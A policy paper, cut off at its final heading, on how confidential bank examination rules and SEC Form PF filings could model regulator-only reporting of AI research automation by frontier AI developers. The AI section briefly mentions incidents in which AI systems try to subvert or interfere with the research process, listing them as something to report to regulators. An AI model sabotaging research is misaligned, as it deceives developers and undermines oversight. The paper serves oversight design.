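# Confidential Bank Supervision and Form PF as Models for Reporting AI Research Speedups to Regulators Only

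## What regulator-only reporting is, and what AI research data it would cover

Regulator-only reporting requires a firm to give data to a public authority, which may share the data within government but does not publish them firm by firm. US financial regulators use it widely. Bank supervisors keep what they find inside individual banks confidential, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) collects confidential reports on hedge funds. In 2026, AI policy researchers proposed something similar for the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Those companies would tell the government, but not the public, how much of their research is done by AI systems.

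### Between publication and classification

Public company reporting is an example of full publication. A company whose shares trade on a US exchange files quarterly and annual reports with the SEC (Forms 10-Q and 10-K), plus a Form 8-K when something important happens in between, and anyone can read them. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose extending this system to AI by adding a standing section on AI strategy and risk to the annual report and a dedicated 8-K item for AI incidents. They also point out that changes to the law in 2012 let large private firms avoid public reporting, so a big AI company can avoid these filings for as long as it stays private.

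Classification, at the opposite extreme, restricts information on national security grounds to people who hold a clearance and need the information for their work, and leaking it can be a crime. Executive Order 14409 already provides for classified benchmarking of AI models. According to a proposal in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, this process lacks outside validation because it combines the roles of setting the standards and verifying against them.

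Regulator-only reporting falls between the two. Officials can share the data with another regulator without requiring clearances, and the public can still get totals or averages across several firms that don't reveal any one firm's figures. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank and a bank supervisor, publishes such totals for its examination findings. Its *Supervisory Developments* puts the number of unresolved findings at the eight largest and most complex US banking groups at 121 at the end of 2025. That averages about fifteen per group, but the total doesn't reveal how many any one group has.

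The US government has tried regulator-only reporting once with AI. In January 2024, it invoked the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to gather information privately from AI developers (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*). That September, it proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent but never finalized it.

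### What regulators could not see before 2008

The financial arrangements took much of their present shape from the crisis of 2008. Before the crisis, according to *Transparency and Confidentiality in the Post Financial Crisis World* (Nazareth and Tahyar, 2011), no regulator was responsible for overseeing the risks that large institutions, or activities common to many institutions, posed to the financial system as a whole. Such risks are hard to spot one firm at a time, because a bank can look sound on its own books while the firms that owe it money all stand to lose on the same bet. Academics at a workshop in February 2009 concluded that regulators had neither the ability nor the legal framework to collect and share data on the global financial system, and so could not measure risk across it. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the Financial Stability Oversight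 Council (FSOC) and the Office of Financial Research (OFR). FSOC brings together the heads of the main financial regulators, with some state and insurance representatives, to watch for risks to the whole system. OFR, which is part of the Treasury, collects and analyzes data for the council.

The Office of Financial Research can require reports from financial companies, in some circumstances by subpoena, but it must first use data other agencies already hold whenever possible. The Financial Stability Oversight Council has no direct supervisory power over the companies it monitors. It gathers information, shares it with its members, makes recommendations, and can place a risky non-bank company under the Federal Reserve's supervision.

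### Examination and filing

Regulators get information from banks and hedge funds in different ways. Examiners go into a bank, review how it manages its risks, rate it, and tell its managers in writing what to fix. The Federal Reserve monitors the largest institutions continuously and typically examines each of them several times a year. The resulting examination reports, ratings, supervisory letters and related material are confidential supervisory information (CSI), which even the bank may disclose only as the agency's rules allow. Much of CSI consists of judgments that did not exist as data until the examiners formed them.

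A hedge fund is a private pool of money, usually from wealthy people and institutions such as pension funds, that can borrow heavily and trade in ways ordinary mutual funds cannot. Its adviser is the firm that manages its investments, often along with those of other funds. Form PF is the confidential form on which certain SEC-registered advisers report on the hedge funds and other private funds they manage, including each fund's size, borrowing and trading positions. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, adopted the form in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act. Most filings follow a regular schedule, but since a 2023 amendment, large hedge fund advisers must also file a current report soon after certain events, such as an extraordinary loss.

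The scope of Form PF is in dispute. In April 2026, the CFTC and SEC proposed raising the filing threshold from $150 million to $1 billion in private fund assets (*Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers*). They estimate that this would exempt almost half of current filers while still covering over 90 percent of the assets that advisers report. The agencies also postponed compliance with a set of expanded requirements, adopted in 2024, until July 2027 (*Extension of Compliance Date*).

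A standard form gives regulators the same items from every filer in a category, so they can compare and add up the answers, but they rely on filers to complete it properly. Examiners can check the information behind the reported numbers and notice problems that no form was designed to catch. However, their findings are harder to compare across firms, and regulators need enough skilled examiners to produce them.

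Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants both for AI. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a standing team to examine AI companies' safety practices, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, and confidential quarterly filings on the automation of research. Companies would also file a report within four business days of discovering a material change, similar to a current report on Form PF. ARI cites Forms 10-Q and 8-K as its template and adopts their timetable, but those forms are public, while ARI's filings would be confidential.

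A covered developer is an AI company large enough to fall under an existing or proposed reporting rule of this kind. In ARI's version, the company must have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and must have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Only a handful of companies would qualify.

### The Freedom of Information Act

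The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and another covers reports on the examination and condition of financial institutions.

After the financial crisis, the news company Bloomberg sued the Federal Reserve for the names of banks that had taken emergency loans. Bloomberg won, and the ruling alone would have required such data to be released immediately. Congress then changed the rule for later loans, so that the Federal Reserve normally releases the names after a year. Nazareth and Tahyar use the case to argue that Congress or the regulators, not the courts, should decide what is disclosed, and they doubt that the old exemptions fit the new bodies well. Both were partners in the financial institutions group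 of the law firm Davis Polk & Wardwell, so they were close to the firms that hand over the data, but the legal uncertainty they describe exists whichever side one takes. The exemption for examination reports covers financial institutions, not AI developers, so ARI relies on FOIA's protection for trade secrets and proprietary information.

### AI research automation and research speedup

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of the work of developing AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into four stages: generating and choosing ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code), running them, and analyzing the results. Automation can mean an AI system that suggests hypotheses to a human researcher, or teams of AI systems that carry out every stage.

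A research speedup is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than it would without it. At a speedup of 2, progress that would have taken a year without AI takes six months. At a speedup of 1.2 it takes ten months, and at a speedup of 10 it takes a little over five weeks.

Automation and speedup are easy to confuse, and a company can have a great deal of the first with little of the second. Suppose AI takes over half of the research work, measured by the time people would have spent on it, and does that half instantly. The other half takes as long as before, so the speedup is 2 and cannot go higher. If AI does its half ten times faster instead of instantly, the speedup is about 1.8. In general it is

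speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

where p is the share of the work that AI takes over and k is how many times faster AI does that share. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. It assumes that the steps follow one another and that the mix of work stays the same, neither of which is quite true of research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, set it beside rival pictures. In one of them AI keeps removing the remaining bottlenecks, and the boost to research grows from 20 percent to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond. In another, human researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, and remain central even if progress is very fast.

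At least one company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a number like this in its safety policy. Chan and colleagues quote the threshold as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". That is a speedup of 2 over the historical pace, not over what the company could manage today without AI. The two baselines can differ, because a company that buys far more computing power might move at twice the old pace with no help from AI.

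The data would be collected for much the same reason that the 2010 reforms were adopted. Toner and colleagues describe a possible future in which AI research accelerates enormously inside companies, with few outward signs until the resulting systems start to operate in the world. Officials would learn of the acceleration late, as they did with the risks that built up before 2008. But the knowledge missing before the crisis was largely about connections among many firms and had to be assembled, whereas much of the missing knowledge about AI is held within a few companies, any one of which could matter on its own.

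### The data and why companies hold them back

No company can directly measure its research speedup, so the proposals concentrate on records that could let an outsider judge how far automation has gone. These include the share of computing power used by AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) working inside the company, how researchers divide their time between doing research and directing or checking AI, and the human review rate (the share of AI-produced work that a person examines). Other candidates are spending on computing as a share of the research budget and incidents in which an AI system tried to subvert the research process.

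Some of this data is much more sensitive than the rest. Chan and colleagues rate the breakdown of computing use as highly sensitive, because it would show rivals a company's resources and how productively it uses them. They rate researchers' time as low to moderate, the computing share of spending as moderate, and subversion incidents as moderate to high. They recommend confidential reporting systems for governments, perhaps with the data aggregated across the industry.

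Companies have reasons besides guarding secrets from competitors to keep such figures to themselves. Toner and colleagues note that collecting the data costs money that companies have little incentive to spend, and that a company may prefer to release whatever supports the story it tells investors. Figures on weak human review could also embarrass a company. Chan and colleagues add that fear of government intervention might lead a company to understate how much it has automated. In 2024, many leading developers stopped disclosing how much computing power they use for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of building a model. Fist and colleagues find that the vast majority of the relevant information falls under no disclosure requirement. California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks that cover models in internal use, but don't require any disclosures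 specific to automated research.

There are three positions on how this data should be shared. The first, which ARI supports, is regulator-only reporting, where covered developers would have to file the data confidentially and the government would publish mainly aggregates. The second is that the data should be open to everyone. Fist and colleagues want companies to bring this about as an industry norm, without a legal mandate for these figures. The third is that government should rely on informal requests, invited testimony and voluntary partnerships instead of mandatory filing, because a legal duty could give company lawyers more say over what officials hear. Toner and colleagues raise this concern but do not rule out mandates.

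## How bank examination findings are kept confidential

Three federal agencies examine US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, supervises state-chartered banks that have not joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Reserve supervises the state banks that have joined, along with the holding companies that own banks. States also examine the banks they charter. Each agency has its own rules on confidential supervisory information (CSI), and a bank may hold CSI from two or three of them.

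Suppose, for example, that OCC examiners visit a national bank that has lent heavily against office buildings and find that its managers have never estimated how many of those loans would default if rents fell sharply.

### From examination to public order

At first the finding exists only in the examiners' notes and in their conversations with the bank's staff. The examiners then decide how severely to write it up. In *Modernizing supervision and regulation*, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, describes the options its examiners have. An observation draws attention to a problem without requiring a formal fix. A matter requiring attention (MRA) obliges the bank to fix the problem, and another version covers problems that need immediate attention. The Federal Reserve is reconsidering when examiners should issue MRAs, partly because Bowman thinks unfocused examinations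 led examiners to overlook the risks that caused Silicon Valley Bank to fail in 2023.

Suppose the OCC's examiners issue an MRA about the office loans. It goes into the report of examination, which the bank's board receives. Under the current rule, which the OCC (2026) describes and proposes to change, the bank may share the report with its directors, officers, employees, lawyers and auditors when business requires it, and in some cases with a consultant. The bank needs the OCC's approval to show it to almost anyone else. The FDIC's current rule is stricter. According to the FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026), a bank needs approval for nearly every disclosure beyond its own people. The main exception is that it may share certain examination materials with its parent company.

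The report also contains the bank's CAMELS rating. The letters stand for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each of these, and the bank overall, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The neglected office loans might lower the score for management. The public never sees the rating, and the bank can't disclose it, even if it's good. Bowman notes that the rating can still influence how regulators treat the bank's applications, what the bank pays for deposit insurance, and what it pays to borrow.

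The bank then has to fix the problem, and it may need to show the MRA to people outside the group allowed to see it. Under the OCC's current rule, a candidate for chief risk officer can't see the MRA, even though dealing with it would be a large part of the job. The rule also makes no specific allowance for another bank considering a merger. In both cases the bank has to ask the OCC before sharing the MRA.

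If the bank is slow to fix the problems examiners found, the OCC can escalate. It may begin with written commitments that stay confidential, then move to a formal enforcement order, often a consent order, in which the bank agrees to take certain steps and faces penalties if it doesn't. A draft consent order is confidential, but the order becomes public once both sides have signed it, because federal law requires the banking agencies to publish their final orders. They can delay publication for a reasonable time if it would seriously threaten the bank's safety. The examination report behind the order stays confidential, even if the bank is closed.

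Depositors might therefore learn about the office loans long after the examiners did, or never, if the bank fixed the problem quietly. A similar system for AI would need its own rule about which findings, if any, eventually lead to a public notice, or it would be more secretive than bank supervision.

### The law behind the secrecy

Several laws protect the finding, and each deals with a different way that someone might try to get hold of it.

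The OCC could deny a journalist's FOIA request for an MRA under Exemption 8, which lets an agency withhold material contained in, or related to, reports on the examination, operation or condition of financial institutions. Courts have read those words broadly, and an MRA falls well within them. Exemption 5, which covers privileged memos within and between agencies, overlaps with Exemption 8. Both exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but don't require it to.

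For AI developers, ARI's proposal relies instead on the trade-secret protection in Exemption 4, which the Supreme Court made easier to claim in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). According to the OCC's summary of the ruling, commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private in practice and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. An AI developer's figures on how it uses its computing power could pass this test fairly easily. An examiner's opinion of the developer would be harder to protect, because Exemption 4 covers information that the government obtains from outside, and the opinion is largely the government's own. Congress would probably have to make such findings confidential by statute, and FOIA has a separate exemption for records protected this way.

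A shareholder who sued the bank after the office loans went bad might demand the examination report as evidence. FOIA doesn't determine what a litigant can obtain, so the OCC would invoke the bank examination privilege. Courts recognize this privilege to protect frank exchanges between banks and their examiners, but it is qualified, meaning a judge can override it. It covers the examiners' opinions and recommendations but not purely factual material. In deciding whether to override it, judges consider factors such as the material's relevance, whether the litigant could get the evidence elsewhere, how serious the case is, and whether disclosure would make officials more timid in future. The shareholder would have a good chance of getting the loan files but a much worse chance of getting the examiners' assessment of them. Only the OCC can waive the privilege for its own findings, so the bank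 can't hand over the report even if it would help the bank's defense.

The bank may also have confidential material of its own, such as a memo from its lawyers on whether it misled investors about the loans. A company that shows a privileged memo to an outsider ordinarily risks losing the privilege, but Congress made an exception for banks in 2006. A bank can now give privileged material to a banking supervisor and still withhold it from everyone else. A related provision lets federal agencies share such material with one another without giving up the privilege. These provisions would not protect an AI developer that gave a new AI regulator its lawyers' account of an incident in which a model interfered with research, so the lawyers might well advise the developer to hand over less.

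The agencies' own rules stop a bank from publishing its examination report. These rules have long treated confidential supervisory information (CSI) as the agency's property, even when the bank holds the copy. The OCC's current rule also refers to the federal statute on theft of government property, which provides for fines and prison. Bowman says bank employees face criminal penalties for disclosing CSI without approval, even when the disclosure would make banks safer.

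### How supervisors share findings with one another

The OCC can give its examination reports to other government agencies unless a law prohibits it. The Federal Reserve needs these reports because it supervises the holding companies of national banks, and Congress has told it to rely as far as possible on other agencies' examinations of the banks themselves. Bowman says the Federal Reserve may have to do its own review if it can't see an examination or the work behind it. The FDIC needs ratings to set deposit insurance premiums and warning of banks that may fail.

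Federal Reserve staff may ask a bank's holding company a question that it can't answer without revealing what the OCC found. The bank must then ask the OCC for permission to disclose that information. The OCC generally approves these requests, but it acknowledges that the requirement can cause unnecessary delays.

An agency that receives CSI doesn't gain the right to pass it on. The OCC's restrictions still apply to OCC findings that another agency has copied into its own records. These restrictions are harder to follow when several supervisors have examined the same bank. In a comment on the FDIC's 2026 proposal, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which represents state regulators, warned that a bank could mistake a state's CSI for the FDIC's and release it under the wrong rules. Each additional copy also gives hackers another target. In July 2026, the federal agencies said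 they would limit how they send and store the most sensitive examination data (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*).

Any office that collected AI research data would need rules like these before it shared any of the data. The Commerce Department, intelligence agencies and perhaps state regulators would all have reason to ask for it, and a company would want to know in advance which agencies could see its filings and how they could use them.

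### What the bank can still reveal

A document doesn't become confidential supervisory information (CSI) just because an examiner reads it. The OCC gives the example of a business plan that a national bank wrote for its own purposes and keeps on its own computers. Under the proposed definition, the plan isn't CSI, and the bank can show it to anyone. If the bank sends the OCC a copy in connection with an examination, that copy is CSI, but the bank's own copy is still an ordinary business record. The FDIC's proposal makes much the same distinction.

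Documents that the bank prepares because of the examination, however, can be CSI even though the bank wrote them. For example, its managers' plan for fixing the problem with the office loans is CSI if it summarizes the MRA. Most internal documents about a serious problem probably mix business and regulatory matters, and Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), a law firm's memo to clients, doubts that the new definitions will help much with such documents.

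Banks must also file call reports every quarter, which give their assets, loans, deposits, losses and capital in a standard format, and the agencies post almost all of this online. Anyone can look up how much a bank has lent against commercial property, but not whether examiners think it is managing those loans well. For banks with publicly traded shares, securities law may require them to tell investors something that CSI rules forbid them to mention. The OCC describes an "inherent tension" between the two and asks whether it should let banks reveal some CSI in their regular reports to investors.

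Outsiders who can't see a bank's rating can still form a view of the bank from the many figures that are public, such as those in its call report. AI research has no equivalent of the call report. If an AI developer's figures on research automation went only to regulators, outsiders would have little beyond what the company chose to announce. But a rule that copied the business-records exclusion would leave the developer free to publish its own numbers.

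### The official reasons for secrecy

The agencies say they keep examination findings confidential mainly to encourage candor. Examiners need managers to tell them about problems early, and the OCC argues that managers would hesitate if their comments could become public and provoke a bad reaction. Examiners might also soften their criticism if they knew customers would read it. Agencies similarly argue that their internal memos should be confidential so that staff can disagree before the agency settles on a view.

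Their other major concern is that disclosure could cause the damage supervision is supposed to prevent. A bank lends out most of its depositors' money, so it can't repay them all at once. If the MRA about office loans became public, depositors might withdraw their money and the bank might fail within a week, even if it could have fixed the problem in six months. Even without a run, it could lose investors and business partners.

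The argument about candor carries over to AI better than the one about runs, because it applies to any company that has to describe its own weaknesses to an official. The argument about runs depends on banks having depositors, which AI developers don't have. A developer could lose customers or investors over bad news about how it supervises automated research, but it would be unlikely to collapse within days.

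Both arguments also weaken with time. The OCC reasons that after 25 years most of the people involved have left and most of the criticisms no longer apply, so releasing old findings would hardly discourage anyone from speaking frankly. It asks the public whether a different period would be better. Figures on AI research would probably lose their sensitivity much sooner, since a developer's use of computing power three years ago is a poor guide to what the developer can do today.

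### The 2026 proposals

In June 2026 the FDIC proposed its first major revision of these rules in about thirty years, and the OCC followed with its own proposal in August. Both proposals would keep examination findings from the public but let banks share them more freely in private.

The OCC now says its current rules put too much weight on confidentiality. The FDIC reports that it routinely approves many of the requests it receives, so making banks ask takes time and seems to serve no significant purpose. Bowman, speaking for the Federal Reserve, similarly complains that the rules on confidential supervisory information can stop banks from warning one another about new kinds of fraud. These proposals mostly do not address the broader objections to secrecy from critics who want findings published.

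Each proposal lists the people who could receive CSI from a bank without the bank first asking the agency. The FDIC would require the sharing to be necessary or appropriate for the bank's business, while the OCC would require it to be necessary or appropriate for effective supervision, which sounds narrower. Most recipients outside the bank's corporate family would have to sign a confidentiality agreement that the agency could enforce in court.

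| Recipient | FDIC proposal | OCC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates (companies under common control with the bank) | Allowed, normally without a confidentiality agreement | Allowed without a confidentiality agreement |
| Outside lawyers, auditors, consultants and technology firms | Allowed with an agreement | Allowed with an agreement, if the firm is incorporated in the US and accepts OCC regulation of its work for the bank |
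| Majority shareholder | Allowed with an agreement | Not included, but under consideration |
| Candidate for a senior executive job | Allowed after a job offer, with an agreement | One candidate at a time for each job, with an agreement and the board's approval |
| Possible merger partner | Up to three in five years, with no limit once a merger agreement exists | Up to three for each deal, once good-faith talks have begun |
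| Non-profit group that compiles data from many banks | Not included, but under consideration | Allowed with an agreement, for a limited time |

Simpson Thacher expects the OCC's conditions for outside firms to be controversial and to make it harder for banks to hire lawyers, consultants and auditors, who would have to accept OCC enforcement as if the bank were doing the work itself. As a law firm, Simpson Thacher has an interest in the matter, but the conditions do go well beyond a promise of confidentiality. The agencies also differ on holding companies. The FDIC would let a parent company share its bank's CSI on the same terms as the bank. The OCC left parent companies out because it doesn't supervise them and would find it harder to check whether they were following the rules, though it may still include them.

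The provision for non-profit groups is the closest to what AI policy researchers mean by publishing aggregates. Under the OCC's version, banks could give their findings to a university, a think tank or a trade association, which would combine them, remove the names and publish the totals or use them to lobby for its members. The FDIC only asks for views on the idea, including how to stop readers from working out which bank a figure came from. That problem is manageable with thousands of banks but would be much harder with a handful of covered AI developers, since a company could subtract its own figure from the total and make a good guess at its rivals'.

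#### Old findings

Both agencies would loosen secrecy after 25 years, but in different ways. The FDIC would let a bank disclose CSI that old without approval, provided that the bank complied with privacy and trade-secret law and the FDIC had not told it otherwise. The OCC would change how it responds to FOIA requests. To withhold a record at least 25 years old, it would need good cause as well as an applicable exemption. Personal information in an old report might be good cause. The OCC also asks whether it should itself publish certain findings, such as MRAs or ratings, once they reach a given age, and whether it should first remove the names or combine the data. If it published them, researchers could compare examiners' findings with what later happened to the banks.

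#### Sharing with other agencies

The OCC would replace prior approval with a notice period when a bank wants to give CSI to another federal agency. The bank would send the OCC a copy of what it planned to share. The OCC would have 15 days to object if the recipient was the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, and 30 days if it was any other federal agency, after which the bank could share the information. Agencies other than the Federal Reserve and the FDIC would also have to demand the information and agree in writing to keep it confidential. The FDIC's current rule gives a non-exhaustive list of federal agencies with which it shares CSI. It proposes instead to allow sharing with any federal or state agency when there is good cause. It would consider factors such as the recipient's intended use, whether the information is available elsewhere, and any risk to financial stability.

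#### Criminal penalties

The OCC would also delete the reference to criminal penalties from its rule. It believes the threat of prison discourages lawful disclosures and deters banks from asking for permission. It also notes that the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, that recent court rulings cast doubt on whether leaking such information counts as stealing government property, and that the administration wants fewer criminal penalties for breaking regulations. The criminal statute would remain in force. The OCC says it could still refer a leak to prosecutors but would expect to do so only in extraordinary circumstances. It would also narrow its claim to own the information, mainly to the copies it holds and its right to restrict further disclosure.

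#### Where the proposals stand

Neither agency appears to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. The public had until October 5 to comment on both proposals, after the FDIC's *Disclosure of Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2026) added five weeks.

The Federal Reserve does not appear to have followed with its own proposal. In January, Bowman said it was reviewing ways to define CSI better or to exempt certain uses from the definition, and in August Simpson Thacher still described a change to the Federal Reserve's rules only as possible. The Federal Reserve has less to change because its rules, revised in 2020 following its *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2019), already let banks share CSI with affiliates and outside lawyers without asking first. According to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information*,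 the two proposals would bring the three agencies' rules closer together but leave material differences. A holding company that owned both a national bank and a state bank could still have to work out which agency's finding a document contained before showing it to anyone.

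## How hedge funds report to regulators on Form PF

No examiner has to visit a hedge fund for Form PF to work. The fund's adviser fills it in online.

Suppose an adviser runs hedge funds with $8 billion in assets, including assets the funds bought with borrowed money. One fund has $1 billion from its investors, borrows $4 billion, and puts all $5 billion into US government bonds. If the bonds lose 4 percent of their value, the fund loses $200 million, or a fifth of its investors' money. Its lenders may then demand more collateral (assets pledged to secure a loan), and the fund may have to sell bonds to raise cash. If many funds have bought the same bonds with the same kind of loan, those sales push prices down and the other funds lose money too.

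### The law and the first filings

The Dodd-Frank Act gave the SEC its authority over this data by amending the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The amended text, in the U.S. Code's *Reports by investment advisers*, requires advisers to record each private fund's assets and borrowing (including off-balance-sheet borrowing), its trading positions and practices, the types of assets it holds, and how it values them. Advisers must also record side deals that give some investors better terms than others, and the risk that a counterparty (the firm on the other side of a trade or loan) fails to pay. The SEC must inspect these records periodically, which lets it verify some of what advisers file.

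The SEC can add other items after consulting FSOC, and it can require more from some classes of adviser than from others. This flexibility has allowed the agencies to expand the form, and now to propose shrinking it, without new legislation. A law on AI research data would probably need the same flexibility, since the most useful measures are likely to change faster than Congress can legislate. However, a later administration could then remove much of the required content without repealing the law.

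The SEC and the CFTC adopted Form PF in October 2011, and the SEC has collected data through it since July 2012, two years after the Dodd-Frank Act. Before then, according to the SEC's *Annual Staff Report Relating to the Use of Form PF Data* (2026), officials would have had to rely on commercial databases. Supplying data to these databases was voluntary, so they did not represent the whole industry. By mid-2025, the private funds reported on the form had more than $16 trillion in net assets, up from about $5 trillion in early 2013.

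### Who files, and how old the data are

An SEC-registered adviser must file Form PF if it and its related firms had at least $150 million in private fund assets at the end of their last financial year. The requirement covers advisers to private equity, real estate and venture capital funds as well as hedge funds.

Most advisers file once a year. Those whose financial year matches the calendar year have until April 30, according to Mondaq's *SEC Again Extends Compliance Deadline for Form PF Amendments*. Officials may therefore wait four months for data as of December 31, and then a year for the next filing.

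Large hedge fund advisers file every quarter. An adviser is large if it had at least $1.5 billion in hedge fund assets at the end of any month in the previous quarter and manages at least one qualifying hedge fund, meaning one with net assets of $500 million or more. The $1.5 billion includes assets bought with borrowed money, so an adviser whose funds borrow heavily reaches the threshold with less money from investors. The adviser with $8 billion is large, and its bond fund qualifies.

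According to the OFR's *Hedge Fund Monitor*, a website that publishes hedge fund totals, large advisers have 60 days after the quarter ends to file. Some of the figures are monthly, so a figure for the end of January can reach the SEC as late as May 30, four months later, when a fund that trades every day may have changed a lot.

### What a large hedge fund adviser reports

Every filer reports basic facts about each of its private funds, such as the fund's type, assets, financing, performance and investor concentration. For each hedge fund, the filer also reports the fund's strategy, its main exposures and counterparties, and how it trades. Large hedge fund advisers must also complete a much more detailed section for each qualifying fund.

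The sections on borrowing and exposure let officials work out how much a fund could lose. The simplest measure is leverage, the size of a fund's positions relative to its investors' money. The bond fund has leverage of 5. Many funds get leverage through derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. A fund can use them to bet on $1 billion of bonds while putting down only a small part of that amount, so SEC staff compare the full amount of the bets with the fund's net assets. They also look separately at long positions, which gain when prices rise, and short positions, which gain when prices fall.

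The information on counterparties lets officials see who else could be hurt. If the bond fund borrowed all $4 billion from a single bank, that bank could lose money if the fund can't repay. The fund's lenders may not know how much it owes to others. Officials who can see every large adviser's filing can check whether several funds with similar positions depend on the same bank.

SEC staff look at liquidity in three ways: how quickly the fund could sell its holdings, how soon its investors can withdraw, and how long its lenders have committed to lend. A fund may run into trouble when its investors or lenders can take their money back faster than it can sell its holdings. The bond fund might be right that its bonds will recover within a year, but that won't help if its lenders can ask for their money back tomorrow.

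Form PF mostly collects facts and estimates that the adviser supplies about itself. It doesn't lead to a rating like a bank's CAMELS rating, and an adviser with alarming figures doesn't receive an official finding that it must fix. SEC staff use the data to choose which advisers to examine, and they can quickly generate a summary of an adviser's filings before an examination. A similar form for AI developers could help officials decide which company to visit first, but only if officials also had the power to visit these companies.

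### Who can see a filing

Advisers file Form PF through an electronic system run by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees securities brokers. FINRA passes the data directly to the SEC. Only authorized SEC staff can use the database, and they may share its contents only with colleagues who need them for their work. A committee of senior staff oversees these controls. Staff contact advisers whose figures look wrong or whose filings are missing. In 2018, the SEC announced settlements with 13 advisers that had repeatedly failed to file.

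The SEC shares the Form PF database with FSOC through the Office of Financial Research, and with the CFTC and the Federal Reserve under agreements on how they may use it and must protect it. The SEC also uses the data when it works with other federal regulators and international organizations.

Congress wrote special rules to keep the filings confidential. Exemption 8 only permits an agency to withhold bank examination reports, but Congress took Form PF filings out of FOIA altogether, both at the SEC and at any other body that receives them from the SEC. The U.S. Code also provides that nobody can compel the SEC to disclose a filing, whatever other laws say, with three exceptions:

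- The SEC can't withhold the information from Congress if Congress agrees to keep it confidential.
- The SEC can't refuse another federal agency, or a self-regulatory organization such as FINRA, that asks for the information for a purpose within its jurisdiction.
- The SEC must obey a federal court order in a case that the SEC or the United States has brought.

State regulators and private litigants are not on this list. An investor who sued the bond fund's adviser could not force the SEC to hand over its copy of the filing, whereas a judge can sometimes override the privilege that protects bank examinations. FSOC and every other recipient must keep the data as confidential as the SEC does.

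The ban on compelling disclosure doesn't stop the SEC from choosing to publish information, but the law separately limits disclosure of proprietary information. The SEC must treat this information like facts it learns while examining an adviser. It includes trading strategies, trading data, "analytical or research methodologies" and computer hardware or software containing intellectual property. The last two categories were written for investment firms but would fit an AI developer almost as well. If Congress copied the provision, developers would not need the trade-secret exemption that ARI's proposal relies on.

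These duties apply only to officials, so they don't stop an adviser from showing its own Form PF to an investor, whereas a bank can't freely show anyone its examination report.

Congress also requires the SEC to report every year on how it has used the data to protect investors and markets. The SEC's staff published the thirteenth report in March 2026. The report is public, so outsiders get some idea of how officials use the confidential filings.

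### Current reports

Quarterly filings are of limited use in a crisis that lasts a week, so in May 2023 the SEC added current reports, which large hedge fund advisers have had to file since December 2023 (SEC, 2023). The adviser must report certain events at a qualifying hedge fund as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours at the latest, including weekends and holidays.

The SEC lists eight kinds of event:

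- The fund suffers an extraordinary investment loss.
- Its lenders or trading partners sharply increase the collateral they require.
- It fails to meet a demand for collateral, or determines that it can't meet one.
- A counterparty defaults.
- A prime broker (a bank or broker that lends to the fund and handles its trades) ends or materially restricts the relationship.
- Something seriously disrupts the operations the fund depends on, such as trading or valuing its assets.
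- Investors ask to withdraw a large amount of money.
- The fund can't pay investors who want to withdraw, or suspends withdrawals for more than five business days in a row.

An extraordinary loss is a loss of at least 20 percent of the fund's value within ten business days. The bond fund would reach that threshold by losing $200 million in one day, or $20 million a day for ten days. So that funds don't have to do a full valuation every day, the SEC lets them use the last price of any asset they value less often and ignore accrued fees. As a result, a fund that holds mostly rarely priced assets could take longer to reach the threshold than one whose assets trade constantly.

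The SEC originally proposed a deadline of one business day. Many commenters objected that an adviser's staff would be busy dealing with the crisis and might file inaccurate reports. The SEC gave advisers more time and used check boxes for much of the form so that they would not have to write long explanations during an emergency. It also dropped a proposed trigger based on changes in a fund's available cash.

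Commenters also disagreed about the loss threshold. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thought a 20 percent loss in ten days would be a significant event for any hedge fund and could make some insolvent. The Alternative Investment Management Association (AIMA), which represents hedge funds, and an affiliated group warned that the SEC might receive many reports of little value in a falling market. The SEC thought a cluster of reports could itself be useful, because its staff could see which funds were in trouble, look for what they had in common, and contact their lenders and other funds with similar positions.

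ARI's four-business-day deadline for AI companies is a little longer than the SEC's, but the bigger difference is that a material change triggers it. Some commenters wanted the SEC to limit or better explain the materiality tests in its proposal, and the SEC responded by relying more on percentages and yes-or-no questions. An AI rule could do the same by requiring a report if, for example, AI agents' share of a company's research computing rose by more than a set amount in a month. Without a number, each company's lawyers would have to decide what counts as material, and two companies could reach different answers about the same change.

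The 2023 amendments also created quarterly event reports for advisers to private equity funds, which buy and run whole companies. These advisers must report certain events, such as investors removing the firm that runs a fund, within 60 days of the end of the quarter. The SEC had first proposed immediate reporting.

### What the public sees

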